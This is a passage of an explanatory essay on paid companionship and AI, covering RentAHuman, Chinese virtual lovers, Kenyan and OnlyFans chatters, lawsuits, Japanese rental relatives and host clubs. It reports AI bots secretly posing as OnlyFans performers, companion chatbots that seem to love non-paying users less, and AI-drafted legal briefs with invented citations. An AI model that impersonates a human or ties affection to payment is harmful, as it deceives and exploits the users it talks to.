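People signed up far faster than work appeared. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, and by December RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* claimed more than 787,000 profiles. Liteplo's profile on *RentAHuman*, a page from the start-up investor Y Combinator, claims 500,000 users and US$20,000 in monthly recurring revenue in the first fortnight, or four cents per user. A WIRED reporter who offered his services at US$20 an hour, well below the site's default of US$50, at first heard nothing, according to Futurism's *Boss Moves*.

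Two studies counted the listings. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 that were publicly visible on 20 February. The median price was US$25 per worker. The listings offered 12,049 places, because one listing can have places for hundreds of people to do the same small job, such as following a social media account. Workers had filled 295 of those places, or 2.4%. (The paper at one point treats the 295 as filled listings, but 168 of the 303 were still open.) The listings had drawn 50,953 applications, more than 170 for every place filled. Of the 37 listings marked "completed", 35 showed no worker hired.

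By the end of May, RentAHuman had more listings. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 981 listings, 980 from RentAHuman and one from a smaller rival. Requesters had cancelled 531 of them. Removing advertisements and other posts that offered no work left 779 tasks, of which 48.5% required someone to do something in the physical world. Two rival sites were nearly empty in May and still were in August.

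It is unclear how many of the customers were AI agents. In the February data, 99 of the 303 listings arrived through channels built for software, but people can use those channels too. In May, 72 of the 779 tasks were labeled as coming from an agent or bot, and those 72 came from 20 displayed names. The labels are also unreliable. In February, the site marked 300 of the 303 listings as coming from a human, including all 99 that arrived through the software channels. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the listings.

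Of the tasks with an agent or bot label, 75% required physical action, compared with 44.7% of those with a human label. This fits the idea that software hires people mainly for physical work. But 30 of the 72 tasks were research fieldwork, so the difference may reflect what a few customers needed.

RentAHuman shows that an AI agent can book and pay a person. It is not evidence of much demand from AI agents, or of any demand for companionship. In December, its home page led with sign-holding, design comparisons and data collection. But the number of people who signed up suggests that a service offering simple, well-specified work would have little trouble finding applicants.

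### Interpreting a persona or repeating an AI's words

Gu's performer interprets Charlie and decides what he would say about the lunch in front of them, whereas the women in the echoborg experiments speak words chosen for them.

Interpreting a character takes the same preparation and judgement as any other commission. Speech shadowing is much easier to learn. Corti and Gillespie trained graduate students to do it and report that a practised speaker can gesture to match the words while repeating them. Nobody in these experiments had to keep going for more than ten minutes, however. During a day in role, a speaker with a chatbot in her ear would also have to decide how to say "I missed you", whether to take the client's hand and what to do if the connection failed during a meal.

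An earpiece would, however, solve the problem of the private history. A chatbot with access to months of logs could prompt the performer with the running joke at the right moment, so Gu would not have to explain it first. But this would expose Gu's most intimate conversations to a stranger, who would remember some of them after the day was over. A performer could instead read a short summary beforehand and improvise, which would pass on some of the history and leave her free to choose her own words.

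Easier work normally pays less because more people can do it, but the available prices are a poor guide. Over an eight-hour day, 720 yuan comes to about US$13 an hour, not counting the cost of a wig or the performer's preparation time. The person with the sign in Budapest earned US$35 an hour for standing in a square. The first was a regular service and the second an art project, so the difference in pay reflects novelty more than skill. Steady work repeating an AI's words would probably pay much less than holding the sign did, because so many people compete for each job on RentAHuman.

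Pay might not fall far, for two reasons. A client has to find the performer convincing and feel safe with her, so not just anyone can play Charlie. And the hobbyists who now accept low fees would enjoy the work much less if they only repeated lines, so they might ask for more money or refuse.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a program chooses the words. A cosplayer who chooses her own words is responsible if she humiliates a client or presses for gifts. If a chatbot feeds those lines to a speaker, the company behind the chatbot is partly responsible for the harm, but the client sees only the speaker. In the second echoborg experiment, 22 of 28 people attributed the program's words to the speaker, which suggests that the client would blame the speaker. A client who knew about the earpiece might judge differently, but she would still have heard the insult from a person who could have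 stayed silent.

The company behind a performer may also be hard to see. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a legal commentary on RentAHuman, points out that an AI agent there usually works for a company or a developer. It also cites the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, who warned some forty years ago that a company could lose all its people without anyone noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same. The same could happen at a companionship business whose customers still saw a human performer, if software had taken over the booking, the script and the decision to pay.

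A performer's ability to refuse a line depends partly on who controls her pay. *Rent a human*, from the German technology news site heise online, reports that RentAHuman pays for physical tasks only after the worker has sent proof, such as photographs, and the AI agent is fully satisfied. Under that rule, a speaker who refused to repeat something cruel could lose her whole fee. A cosplayer who has taken half in advance risks less, and she can explain to the client why she stopped.

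## Paid chat partners and the AI that takes over their work

Some paid companions work only through messages and calls, selling attention and usually a persona. A chatbot can now provide most of the same service, so if AI is taking work from any paid companions, it should be taking work from these.

### Virtual lovers

Since 2014, people in China have been able to hire a "virtual lover" (虚拟恋人), who acts as a boyfriend or girlfriend by text, voice message or video call. Customers order from small shops on the marketplace Taobao, the forum Baidu Tieba or WeChat. Sixth Tone's *Understanding the Logic of China's Virtual Love Trade*, by researchers who interviewed lovers, shop owners and clients, reports that most lovers were under 25 and fitted the work around university or an office job. More lovers were women than men, but female customers outnumbered male ones by about three to one. Unless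 the men had far more clients each, some women must have had female clients. Recruits told the shops whether they would accept clients of their own sex.

The client chooses the role. A woman might order a caring "uncle next door", who greets her in the morning, checks at lunchtime that she has eaten, listens to her complaints about school and says goodnight. Other clients want a tyrannical boss or an abusive stepmother.

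In 2014, lovers charged up to 450 yuan a month for at least an hour of messages or calls a day. By 2018, a month with a top-rated lover could cost 1,999 yuan. *Virtual boyfriends a match for China's single women* (Li and Roxburgh, 2019) reported that 30 minutes of texting cost only a few yuan, while a client who wanted to phone whenever she liked could pay several thousand a month.

The virtual lovers kept much less than this. An hour a day for 450 yuan a month is 15 yuan an hour, and shops regularly took half, which left 7.50. A lover who charged 1,999 yuan a month for the same hours would have kept about 33 yuan an hour after the same cut. That falls within the 17 to 78 yuan an hour that a cosplayer keeps after paying for her wig, an expense virtual lovers don't have.

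Some shops also employed people to write the lovers' lines. Tan and Xu, who did fieldwork among male virtual lovers, describe part-time "emotion consultants" and strategists who earned around 800 yuan a month writing phrases for situations a lover might face, such as a client asking about his private life. So these shops had separated writing the words from sending them before chatbots could do either job well.

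One male lover told the Sixth Tone researchers that replies "from the heart" worked better than stock phrases but wore him out. He compared himself to a computer game character whose power takes time to recover. Exhausted lovers usually quit rather than fight for better terms. Tan and Xu see the trade as a sign that social relations in China are turning, though incompletely, into relations of production. The men they studied sold the ordinary work of a boyfriend and said they did not sell sex or meet their clients.

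Most clients don't seem to have wanted a meeting either. *Virtually girlfriends* (2021), a study of female customers, argues that women hired male virtual lovers to relieve the frustrations of daily life, not to find a partner offline. Robin, a 19-year-old student who had spent more than 1,000 yuan, told Li and Roxburgh that other people might think her fussy if she talked about serious stress, but the men she paid had to reassure her.

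A chatbot can reassure Robin too, and she loses nothing if it can't meet her. It would suit another client in the Sixth Tone research less well. He was a shy student at a top university who hired a virtual girlfriend because he almost never talked to girls, so part of the value for him was that a girl was answering.

Software was competing for these customers before the current generation of chatbots. XiaoIce, which began as a side project at Microsoft, let WeChat users build a virtual boyfriend or girlfriend, and Chen (2021) reported that it had 150 million users in China. That figure includes people who used XiaoIce in other ways, such as a phone assistant, so it is a poor guide to how many had a virtual partner. Around the same time, China Daily interviewed human virtual lovers, one of whom said he found it fulfilling to cheer up a sad client. The two services coexisted, at least while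 chatbots were much worse at conversation.

### Text role-play and the partner who stops replying

Otome fans also practise text role-play, known as yu C (语C, short for "language cosplay"), in which participants write messages in the voice of a chosen character. In the paid form that Zhou studied alongside cosplay commissions, women write as the games' male lovers. Zhou describes otome games and the practices around them as a temporary space for trying out relationships, as far as possible from the constraints of real life.

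In August 2026, Huxiu (虎嗅网) published an interview with Da Pao (a pseudonym), who had spent nearly ten years in the Chinese anime and games scene. Da Pao said that people used to perform all yu C, mostly for women, but that AI was gradually taking over many otome characters. Da Pao thought the biggest problem with human partners was that they had lives of their own. A partner might chat happily one day, be busy the next and never write again, whereas a chatbot replies immediately at any hour.

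But a chatbot's affection can also depend on payment. Da Pao said that users can chat for free but soon have to pay for phone calls or the next part of the story, and that a character seems to love a user a little less if she doesn't pay. Developers are also trying to make characters seem to have lives of their own, which is what made human partners unreliable. Newer companions post updates and have small adventures while the user is offline, so that they seem less like a customer service desk.

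Da Pao's explanation is plausible, but it is one insider's impression, given without figures, and it doesn't separate paid partners from hobbyists. If chatbots mostly replaced hobbyists, fans may have lost writing partners without anyone losing income.

A client might switch to an AI to save money. EVE, a 3D companion app released in 2026, costs 68, 128 or 328 yuan a month, depending on how much the user wants to chat. The most expensive plan costs about a sixth of what a top-rated virtual lover could charge in 2018. The cheapest human company is harder to undercut, since 68 yuan would buy nearly seven hours of texting with a person at five yuan per half hour.

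Nobody seems to have published prices, orders or earnings for virtual lovers or yu C partners both before and after AI companions became good. The available prices for human partners date from 2014 to 2019, when rates for the best virtual lovers were rising. Only testimony, therefore, supports the claim that AI has displaced paid chat partners in China. Even a clear fall in orders would be hard to interpret, because some women who once paid for messages may now spend the money on a day with a cosplayer.

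### Chat workers in Kenya

Clients of virtual lovers know they are paying someone to play a part. On other services, customers believe the affection is real or don't know who is writing.

Michael Geoffrey Asia trained as an air cargo agent in Nairobi but could not find work in aviation. He took a job labelling data for the outsourcing company Sama, which paid too little to support his family, and then a second job as a "text chat operator" for New Media Services. *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy* (Asia, 2025) describes the work for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project in which workers document their own industries. Asia also interviewed seven colleagues.

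The advertisement promised "interactive and creative communication", but Asia used fake profiles to hold romantic and sexual conversations with strangers. He usually had three to five personas available at once. On a given day he might be both Jessica, a 24-year-old lesbian student from California, and Joe, a 30-year-old gay man from Florida. Several workers ran the same profile in shifts, so Asia often had to read days of messages from people he had never met and continue the conversation as though he had written them. He could not refuse or skip a conversation.

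The company paid five US cents for each message that reached a minimum length. Someone who sent one message a minute without a break would earn US$3 an hour, but Asia also had to read old conversations. His screen showed how many messages he had sent, and the company tracked how quickly he replied and how long customers stayed. Workers who fell behind could receive a warning, get less work or lose the job.

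A non-disclosure agreement barred Asia from telling anyone what he did. His wife, asleep a few metres away with their children, thought he was fixing computer servers. He writes that he became withdrawn at home and felt guilty at the church where he served. One colleague told him the work had damaged her faith, and another told him their partner had left and taken their two-year-old son.

The company sometimes checked that its workers were not bots. During one check, Asia found himself insisting that he was a real woman and describing "his" periods, although he only had to show that he was human.

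According to 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder and had trouble having sex. He was also spending eight hours a day labelling pornography for an AI company, so the chat work may not have caused all of these problems. He chose which colleagues to interview, so their accounts show how the work can affect people but not how often it does.

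Asia's evidence about AI is weaker than his evidence about the job. 404 Media calls him "the human labor behind AI sex bots", and Wilkins, in Futurism, describes his testimony as an account of the work behind romantic chatbots. In his preface, Asia also says that he impersonated and trained AI companions, but he later presents both as suspicions that the company never confirmed. He suspects this because customers asked whether he was real, and because the system recorded everything he wrote and passed conversations smoothly from one worker to another. A site that sold fake human profiles would give the same impression. His messages may well have trained a chatbot, but he has first-hand knowledge only of people pretending to be other people.

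People outside Kenya do this work too. In an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2023) and VICE World News, a 37-year-old man in London worked undercover as "Julie", one of the invented women on a paid sex-chat service. The people running these profiles earned very little.

Other businesses give real people invented histories. ICIJ (2026), a network of investigative journalists, examined dating sites run by the Social Discovery Group, where customers pay for each interaction. Intermediaries recruit models and influencers, who supply photographs and videos, use aliases and have to keep customers engaged. Their biographies often mention a cheating lover or a death in the family. One woman who used the sites discovered that the man who had proposed to her was already married.

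### Hired writers and AI on OnlyFans

Customers on OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for pornography, often write to a real performer they have seen many times, but someone else may answer. According to Vice, performers can earn 50 to 60% of their income through messages, by charging for chats and photographs and encouraging tips. Popular performers receive far more messages than they can answer, so agencies hire "chatters", many of them in Pakistan, India or the Philippines, to write as them. Kamal, who spoke to Vice from Pakistan, said chatters work eight-hour shifts and handle the inboxes of three or four performers at a time. He did not think fans cared much if the tone of the messages changed.

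Some fans spend enough to make the effort worthwhile for agencies. In October 2026, the Japanese company behind FanPort, a fan club platform built around chat, held a contest for the performer who could sell the most to a single fan. サクセス株式会社's *【AI分析】ファン1人が1ヶ月で23回購入、売上約77万円* (2026) reports that the winner sold about 770,000 yen (roughly US$5,000) of content in a month. The performer and the fan chatted for about 19 hours over 13 days and exchanged 1,126 messages. The performer made 32 offers, and the fan accepted 23.

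At Asia's rate of five cents, 1,126 messages would cost about US$56. The comparison is rough, because FanPort was advertising its best result and the fan paid for pictures as well as conversation. But if a writer costs so little compared with what a big spender brings in, saving on wages is a small part of what an agency gains from AI. The larger gain may be that software can answer every subscriber immediately, including those who spend too little to justify a person's time. In that case, the AI would be having some conversations that no chatter ever had.

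Agencies have replaced some of the chatters too. Reuters' *AI bots talk dirty so OnlyFans stars don't have to* (2024) found agencies that said they used AI to write to subscribers, with fewer human chatters or none. Software companies advertised these tools openly to agencies, but nobody told the subscribers. In December 2024, Gülen's *Your OnlyFans partner might be AI* summarised a WIRED investigation that also found AI increasingly taking over from chatters. This evidence is better than the evidence for China because the agencies were describing their own practice. But agencies have reason to boast about their technology, and there appears to be no count of chatters before and after the change.

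Other performers tell fans they are paying for AI. IBTimes UK's *OnlyFans Star Lily Phillips Launches $9.99 AI Sex Twin* (2026) describes a product that offers chats, pictures and live video calls with an AI version of Phillips. Elaina St James, who is 58 and earns more than US$10,000 a month on OnlyFans, told Polyester's *OnlyFans Twins* that she would like to retire one day and sees AI as a way to keep her brand going. Her AI twin can also act out fantasies she considers too dangerous to perform herself.

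Many performers are less hopeful. According to McGill University's *New ownership raises questions for the online creators* (2026), Emmanuelle Vaast, a professor who studies the site, found that they worried more about AI than about the site's change of owner and realised they might become obsolete. A twin lets a well-known performer answer thousands of fans at once, but leaves less of the fans' money for performers still building a following.

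### The lawsuits

In *N.Z. v. Fenix*, filed in California in 2024, subscribers sued OnlyFans' operator and several agencies over who was writing to them. They alleged that agencies gave chatters scripts, as in a call centre, and software that let a whole team use one performer's account.

In December 2025, the court dismissed the case but allowed the subscribers to revise it. The judge also rejected a wiretapping claim because the chatters had allegedly read messages after they arrived rather than in transit, according to Goldman (2025), in *OnlyFans Defeats “Chatter Scam” Claim*. The court ordered the subscribers' own lawyers to pay US$13,000 in all over briefs that contained hidden AI writing and invented citations. One of the lawyers had used ChatGPT to help draft the briefs and hadn't noticed how much it had changed.

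The revised case did only a little better. In May 2026, the court permanently dismissed the fraud and racketeering claims and most of the breach-of-contract claims, as internetcases' *OnlyFans “chatter” fraud case survives in part* (2026) reports. The subscribers had not specified which false statements each of them had seen and relied on. OnlyFans' terms also disclosed that third parties might be involved, and a promise that fans could "direct message" a performer was not part of the contract.

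The court did reject part of OnlyFans' main defence, which relied on Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. It ruled that the law protected OnlyFans from claims that it had failed to police other people's messages, but not from claims about the site's own promises of authentic contact.

A privacy claim against the agencies survived. US law bars video services from knowingly disclosing which videos an identifiable customer has asked for or watched. Tushnet (2026) explains in *contract, 230, and lack of specificity defeat “chat scam” claims against OnlyFans* that the subscribers said they had sent performers their full names and photographs of their faces, and that agencies had let chatters see these along with records of what each fan had requested. The claim depends on who read the fans' messages. An agency that replaced its chatters with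 AI might escape it, because the law concerns disclosure to a person, even though fans would still be paying for a performer who wasn't there.

Goldman, a law professor who has written about fake online conversations for about twenty years, expects many more lawsuits from people who thought they were talking to a human. Hidden AI makes such cases easier to imagine but perhaps harder to prove, because software run by a single agency may not leave the logins from several countries and the former employees who can testify that a team of chatters does.

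Court Watch's *OnlyFans Sued After Two Guys Realized They Might Not Actually Be Talking* describes another suit, in which two former subscribers from Illinois say they would have paid less, or not subscribed, had they known they were not talking to the performers themselves. If they are right about their own wishes, they were paying extra for one particular woman, which is not a human premium in the usual sense, and a human chatter in Manila disappoints them just as a bot would. A client who orders an "uncle next door" from a Taobao shop has no particular person in mind and may care less who writes the messages.

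### Hosts and hostesses

Workers at Japanese host and hostess clubs seem like natural buyers of AI writing tools, because their job continues after the customer goes home and a tool that drafted affectionate messages to dozens of regulars would save them hours. *2010年代後半から2020年代前半「ホストクラブ」における労働者としての「ホスト」の在り方と価値形成* (佐々木, 2024), a Keio University graduation thesis based on fieldwork in Tokyo's Kabukicho district, describes hosts who perform emotional labour for customers in the club and for a wider public on social media.

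No published study or detailed news report appears to document hosts or hostesses using chatbots to write messages to customers. Some probably do, since anyone with a phone can do it and the customer need never find out. A host who does this takes a risk that an OnlyFans agency does not, because his customer will soon meet him in person and may mention something tender that he is supposed to have written.

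### Who is answering

Someone who buys companionship by text has almost nothing but the words to show who is writing, and the words are now a poor guide. People who read the answers in the first echoborg experiment could tell a person from Cleverbot, but current chatbots write far better. When the security company Malwarebytes looked into flirtatious accounts that were steering gamers towards paid pages, it was unclear whether the messages came from people with scripts, simple bots or generative AI (*Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human*, 2026).

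The timing of replies doesn't show whether a person or an AI is writing them, either. A team of chatters working in shifts can answer all night, with notes on everything the customer has said, and a companion app can make its character go quiet for an afternoon as though he were busy.

Pictures and video have been more revealing. Some customers of the dating sites that ICIJ investigated learned the truth when they came across their suitors elsewhere. Two women whose suitors had claimed to be straight found them in gay films and other online content, and a gay woman found her love interest in straight erotica. The dating studio that Anthropic uncovered still needed people for video calls, but a live call is becoming weaker evidence that the customer is talking to a real person, since Phillips's AI twin sells them too.

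This uncertainty can hurt honest sellers. The customer in the earlier example would pay 50 yuan for an hour of text chat with a person and 20 yuan for an hour with a bot. If she believes that half of all supposedly human partners are bots, she may offer about 35 yuan. Some human partners will refuse to work for that, which raises the share of bots and gives her reason to offer even less. This isn't a problem for customers who don't care who is writing, or who trust a partner they have known for years. But a new partner who wants to charge the full price for a human will have to prove they are one, and the surest way is to meet the customer in person.

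## Rental partners and relatives in Japan

Agencies in Japan were selling in-person company long before chatbots offered an alternative. In 1991, Japan Efficiency, a Tokyo company that trained corporate employees, began hiring out actors as relatives. By May 1992, it had 21 clients and a waiting list of 84. Other agencies now rent out girlfriends, boyfriends, friends and wedding guests.

Sometimes only the client and the performer know about the arrangement. If a man takes a rented girlfriend home, his parents may think they are meeting a future daughter-in-law. A child whose mother hires an actor to play his father may grow up believing that the actor is his real father.

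### Prices and rules

A rental girlfriend or boyfriend usually costs 3,000 to 6,000 yen an hour (about US$20 to US$40), often with a minimum booking, according to *A quick guide to Japan's rental romance agencies*, a Valentine's feature by Mitrovic for Time Out Tokyo. In 2019, one Tokyo agency charged 6,000 yen an hour with a two-hour minimum (SoraNews24, 2019). First-time clients there could choose their companion at no extra charge. A service in Nagoya offered boyfriends aged 19 to 57, whose looks Japan Today called more attainable than those of their Tokyo rivals.

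The client also pays for the outing. Ashcraft, a writer for the games site Kotaku, reported an itemised bill of 69,029 yen for a date with a rental boyfriend some years ago. Of that, 30,029 yen (44%) went on a meal, karaoke, crepes, accessories and arcade games. Cheng Xin, the Hangzhou student who hired a cosplayer, probably spent a similar share of her total on the outing.

Dates take place in public. Rent-Kano, which Mitrovic calls the industry heavyweight, forbids anything physical, including hugs and kisses. A student who rented a boyfriend for an hour in 2026 wrote for ieiMedia, a journalism programme for students abroad, that prices and rules vary but the dates are never sexual. Yuichi Ishii, who runs Family Romance, an agency for stand-in relatives, writes on the *Philosophy & Beliefs* page of his official website that he never exchanges personal contact details with clients or meets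 them privately.

These rules provide some of the protection that cosplay clients in China gain by mostly choosing women as performers. Those clients agree on touch with each performer separately. Japanese agencies routinely send a woman to meet a man she doesn't know, so they need limits that apply to everyone.

A law in Aichi Prefecture, which includes Nagoya, also seems to cover rental partners, though it doesn't mention them. Under it, businesses that send staff out to accompany customers of the opposite sex can be fined up to 300,000 yen for recruiting minors for the work.

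### Company without a character

A rental girlfriend plays a role but takes on little of a persona. Alice Onizuka, who works for the agency Koikano under an assumed name, seemed to Mitrovic to bring her own personality to the date. Most of Rent-Kano's companions have no training as performers. Clients book them because a friend has dropped out of a concert, they are tired of eating alone on business trips, or they want to practise dating.

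Some clients pay for friendship rather than romance. Vice's *The Women You Can Rent as Your BFF* describes a woman called Nonna who paid US$50 an hour to spend time with Ruri, a 27-year-old "rental friend" from the agency Client Partners.

So some people pay for attention and physical presence with almost no persona attached. Cosplay clients usually say they book for the character, but some may also want what Nonna wanted, and the character makes it easier to ask for. One Chinese client found that after several commissions the dates felt like outings with a friend.

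Consent is straightforward on these dates because both people know what they have agreed to. The client can still become attached. The student who wrote for ieiMedia found that the hour felt more like a real date than any back home. But the client stops paying when the date ends, whereas a customer at a host club can keep buying drinks to please her host.

Mitrovic explains the demand partly by Japanese etiquette. Because people distinguish their true feelings (*honne*) from what they show in public (*tatemae*), many hesitate to burden friends with their troubles and find it easier to open up to someone whose role is already settled. This motive is not unique to Japan. Robin, the Chinese student who paid virtual lovers, also worried about what other people would think if she talked about serious stress.

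### Acting for an audience

Family Romance charges at least 20,000 yen (about US$130) per person for a stand-in relative, according to *Family Stand-in Service in Japan*, on Yuichi Ishii's official site. After a free consultation, the client receives an estimate and can see photographs of the proposed actor. Before the event, the client briefs the actor on the family's names, history and shared memories. The company advertises stand-ins for school open days, memorial services and meetings with a future spouse's parents.

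In 2009, the Tokyo agency Office Agents charged 20,000 yen for each hired wedding guest, plus 5,000 if the guest sang or danced and 10,000 for a heartfelt speech. One groom, who was marrying for the second time and did not want to invite the same people again, hired all thirty guests on his side, which would have cost him 600,000 yen at the basic rate.

Nearly twenty years ago, Ryuichi Ichinokawa founded the Heart Project, which supplies stand-in relatives and extras. He has hired dozens of people to act as reporters with cameras and voice recorders, according to *Families For Hire!* (Kageyama and Tang, 2025).

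Unlike the client and the performers, the audience has not consented to the performance. How much that matters depends on what people do because they believe it. AFAR's *The Incredibly True Story of Renting a Friend in Tokyo* describes a high-school student who hired 21 women to pose for one cheerful Instagram photo, which did very little harm to the people who saw it.

The Week's *Inside Japan's booming rent-a-friend industry* describes a man called Hayato who introduced a hired girlfriend, Miyabi, to his parents. He later told them that she loved her career more than him and had transferred to another branch. They may have been sorry to lose a prospective daughter-in-law. The deception is more serious when hired parents meet a future spouse's family. If the future spouse doesn't know the parents are hired either, that person may marry believing they are real in-laws.

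The lie is easiest to defend when the people being deceived are treating the client unfairly. According to the biography on Ishii's official site, his business began in 2004, when a single mother he knew said that her four-year-old son was at a disadvantage in kindergarten interviews because he had no father. Ishii went along as the father, and the boy got in. A school that marks children down for having a single parent has a weak claim to be told the truth about their parents. But another family may have lost the place, and the next single mother will face the same prejudice.

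Reluctance to lie probably reduces demand for rental families. It was the main reason for not using one in a 2019 survey of 1,400 people, according to Unseen Japan, a website about Japanese society. That objection would not apply to renting a girlfriend for an afternoon if nobody else meets her.

### Fathers whose children do not know

On another page of his site, *Human Rental Agency*, Ishii claims to be the hired father in more than 25 families. He says that more than 35 children believe he is their real father and that the longest arrangement has lasted eight years. One visit a month at his company's minimum price would cost a mother 1.92 million yen (about US$12,500) over eight years.

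Here the mother and the actor consent, but the child, who has the most at stake, cannot. Hayato's parents also met a false girlfriend, but their lives did not depend on her. A child may build his idea of himself around a false father. He can also lose that father for reasons he cannot understand, such as his mother running out of money or the actor changing jobs.

When accused of lying, Ishii asks whether Santa Claus is a lie too. The comparison is weak because most children learn the truth about Santa from their parents within a few years, and they don't lose a parent when they do.

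He also says that the child will one day learn the truth, and that he prepares for it. In 2017, however, he told The Atlantic that if the mother never tells her, he must continue indefinitely, through the daughter's wedding and into the role of grandfather. Elsewhere on the site, he argues that payment protects clients from dependence because it gives the relationship a clear end. But it can protect only the mother, since the child doesn't know that anyone is paying.

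Some mothers apparently share these doubts. In *My 35 Children*, Ishii recalls one who said she was making her child live a lie. He tells such mothers that they have made a wonderful decision for their child, but his company earns money only if they go ahead.

A kind man who visits regularly may well do a child good, particularly if classmates bully the child for having no father. The child would get most of that benefit even if the mother introduced the man as a family friend. The deception also lets the child sincerely tell other people that he has a father, but he will suffer for it when he finds out.

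The performer may suffer too. Ishii writes in *Inner Conflicts* that a film actor can leave a role when shooting ends, but a hired father cannot. Anyone might well feel this way after a deceived child runs up and calls him "Daddy". The account is also good publicity for his company, because it makes the performers seem sincere.

### The Family Romance affair

Ishii recalls in *International Attention* that interview requests arrived from around the world after the Atlantic article. In April 2018, The New Yorker published a long article by Elif Batuman that relied heavily on Ishii and people he presented as clients. Ryu Spaeth later retold two of their stories in The New Republic.

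One story concerned "Kazushige Nishida", a widower in his sixties who rented a wife and daughter. The hired daughter eventually helped him make peace with his real daughter. In the other, a single mother called "Reiko Shimada" had for nine years employed a man named Inaba, who turned out to be Ishii, to play her daughter's father. The girl believed he was her real father.

Other writers soon used the stories as evidence. Within weeks, the philosopher Jean Kazez discussed the widower's case in *The Real and the Rented* (2018). An invented case can still be useful in an argument about whether such an arrangement would be wrong. But the widower's story also seemed to show that rented relatives can lead people back to real ones, and it is evidence of that only if it is true.

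Doubts first arose over *Happier Than Real*, a television programme shown in November 2018 on an English-language channel of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. It was about a man who hired a wife, son and daughter after his own wife died. NHK apologised in May 2019 because the man was working for Family Romance. The company said, "We asked a staff member to play the customer," according to The Tokyo Reporter's *NHK apologizes over misleading 'rental family' documentary*. The Japan Times (2019) later reported that the programme had included three false customers. Japan's broadcasting ethics committee issued a formal opinion on the programme in March 2020, which is listed in BPO's *Committee for the Investigation of Broadcasting Ethics*.

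The New Yorker then investigated the article and added an editor's note in December 2020, which The American Conservative's *Japan in the Western Imagination* quotes at length. The magazine had found strong evidence that Nishida, Shimada and Ishii had all made false claims about their lives. Nishida and Shimada had apparently hidden their real names and their marriages, and Shimada's husband was apparently Ishii. Both women said they had changed their names for privacy but insisted that their stories were otherwise true. Ishii denied any deception and gave no clear answer about whether he was married to Shimada.

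Some accounts of the correction also contain errors. Spaeth treats the marriage between Shimada and Ishii as an established fact. Caplan reports in *One of the New Yorker's National Magazine Awards could be rescinded* that the widower was married to his rented wife, a claim that is not in the note.

If Shimada is Ishii's wife, the best-known case of a hired father deceiving a child may not have involved a deceived child. Most of the remaining evidence for the practice comes from Ishii. He may have other clients who hire fathers to deceive their children, but his word is no longer enough to establish that, let alone that he is deceiving 35 children.

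The New Yorker defended its article by saying that the rental of relatives in Japan is well documented. Spaeth objected that the article gave no concrete sense of how many people use such services, and that foreign reporters too readily accept stories about a strange and lonely Japan. Both the defense and the objection are sound. Japan Efficiency and Office Agents were in business before Ishii became famous, so he did not invent the trade. But the trade seems small, judging by those companies' figures, which are also self-reported. Office Agents received about 100 wedding requests a year, although it could call on 1,000 actors.

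Ishii's current claims deserve the same caution. His site still lists the New Yorker article and NHK among his media appearances without mentioning the findings against them. He writes that nobody in Japan had thought of renting a relative when he founded Family Romance in 2009, but Japan Efficiency had done it eighteen years earlier, and about ten agencies were offering the service by 2009. If he visited each of his 25 families once a month, he would be playing a father almost every day while also running a company that claims more than 5,000 registered staff.

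He also says that he has played husband to more than 600 women and turned down more than 150 marriage proposals. If no woman proposed twice, about a quarter of them proposed to him. That would be alarming in a business that says it prevents dependence. If he is exaggerating, it is because he thinks the figure will attract customers.

### Evidence from people who paid

Journalists who cover this trade usually have to ask an agency to find them a client, because clients want secrecy and agencies promise it. The agency then has a strong incentive to choose a happy customer or, as in this case, to supply an employee instead.

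NHK had the same problem with a much less sensitive service, shoe rental at a hotel. A director working for the broadcaster asked the hotel to introduce customers who had rented shoes, and The Japan Times reports that a representative of the sportswear company Mizuno told a junior employee to pose as one. People have little reason to hide that they rented shoes, so the problem came from relying on the seller to find customers.

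Reports by people who hired a companion avoid this difficulty. Ashcraft's itemised bill and the student's account of an hour with a rental boyfriend are better evidence of what clients receive than anything on Ishii's site. They are weaker evidence of why people book, because reporters and curious visitors are unusual clients. Mitrovic went out with Alice, but she still relied on the agencies' answers for much of her account of what customers want.

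Independent fieldwork among the clients of Japanese rental relatives is scarce, and nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of how many clients there are. The most dramatic uses of the service therefore have the weakest evidence, although an ordinary café date is easy for anyone to check. Research on Chinese cosplay commissions has a firmer basis because Wang and Sun found clients through social media and could question them without a company's help.

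### The parts a chatbot could replace

Neither Family Romance nor the four partner agencies in Mitrovic's guide appear to offer an AI companion. Kento Okura, who works as a rental boyfriend for WarmRelation alongside a main job in education, told Mitrovic he worries that people are replacing real connection with AI relationships. Ishii argues that machines cannot replace a held hand, eye contact or a shared meal. Both men sell human companionship and so have an interest in these views, but the shared meal is a good example of what machines cannot replace. Touch is a less convincing example for Rent-Kano, whose companions may not hug clients.

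Prices so far are weak evidence of how better chatbots have affected the value of human company. One agency charged 6,000 yen an hour in 2019, which is now the top of Mitrovic's range for several other agencies. This gives no sign that chatbots have made human company more valuable, but it doesn't prove that they have made it cheaper, since the rates come from different agencies.

The effect of AI probably depends on why someone books. A client who mainly wants to talk after a bad week can get some of that from a chatbot at home. A chatbot can't accompany a client who has a spare concert ticket, though it might make the evening alone less lonely. Someone who needs stand-in parents for a wedding has almost no use for a chatbot, except perhaps to help brief the actors, because the actors have to convince the other guests in person.

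## Host clubs in Japan

A host club is a bar where women pay for the company of male hosts, mostly by buying drinks. Unlike a date with a rental boyfriend, an evening there has no set price, and some women have ended up millions of yen in debt.

The first host club opened in Tokyo in 1966 and served wealthy widows and the wives of company executives. About 1,100 clubs now operate across Japan, according to Jiji Press' *Fewer People Accused in Japan over Host Clubs in 2025* (2026). The anthropologist Akiko Takeyama describes in detail how they work, based on sixteen months of fieldwork in Tokyo between 2003 and 2005. She spent most of it at a long-established club, which she calls Fantasy, in the Kabukicho nightlife district. The prices she gives are twenty years old, but recent reports describe much the same system.

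### From a cheap first visit to the monthly ranking

In *Staged Seduction*, Takeyama describes her first evening with Shin, a host who approached her in the street. She paid 5,000 yen for her table, a bottle of shochu (a distilled spirit) and water. This was about five times what the drinks would have cost in a shop, she notes in her doctoral thesis, *The Art of Seduction and Affect Economy* (2008). The same package normally cost more than 20,000 yen.

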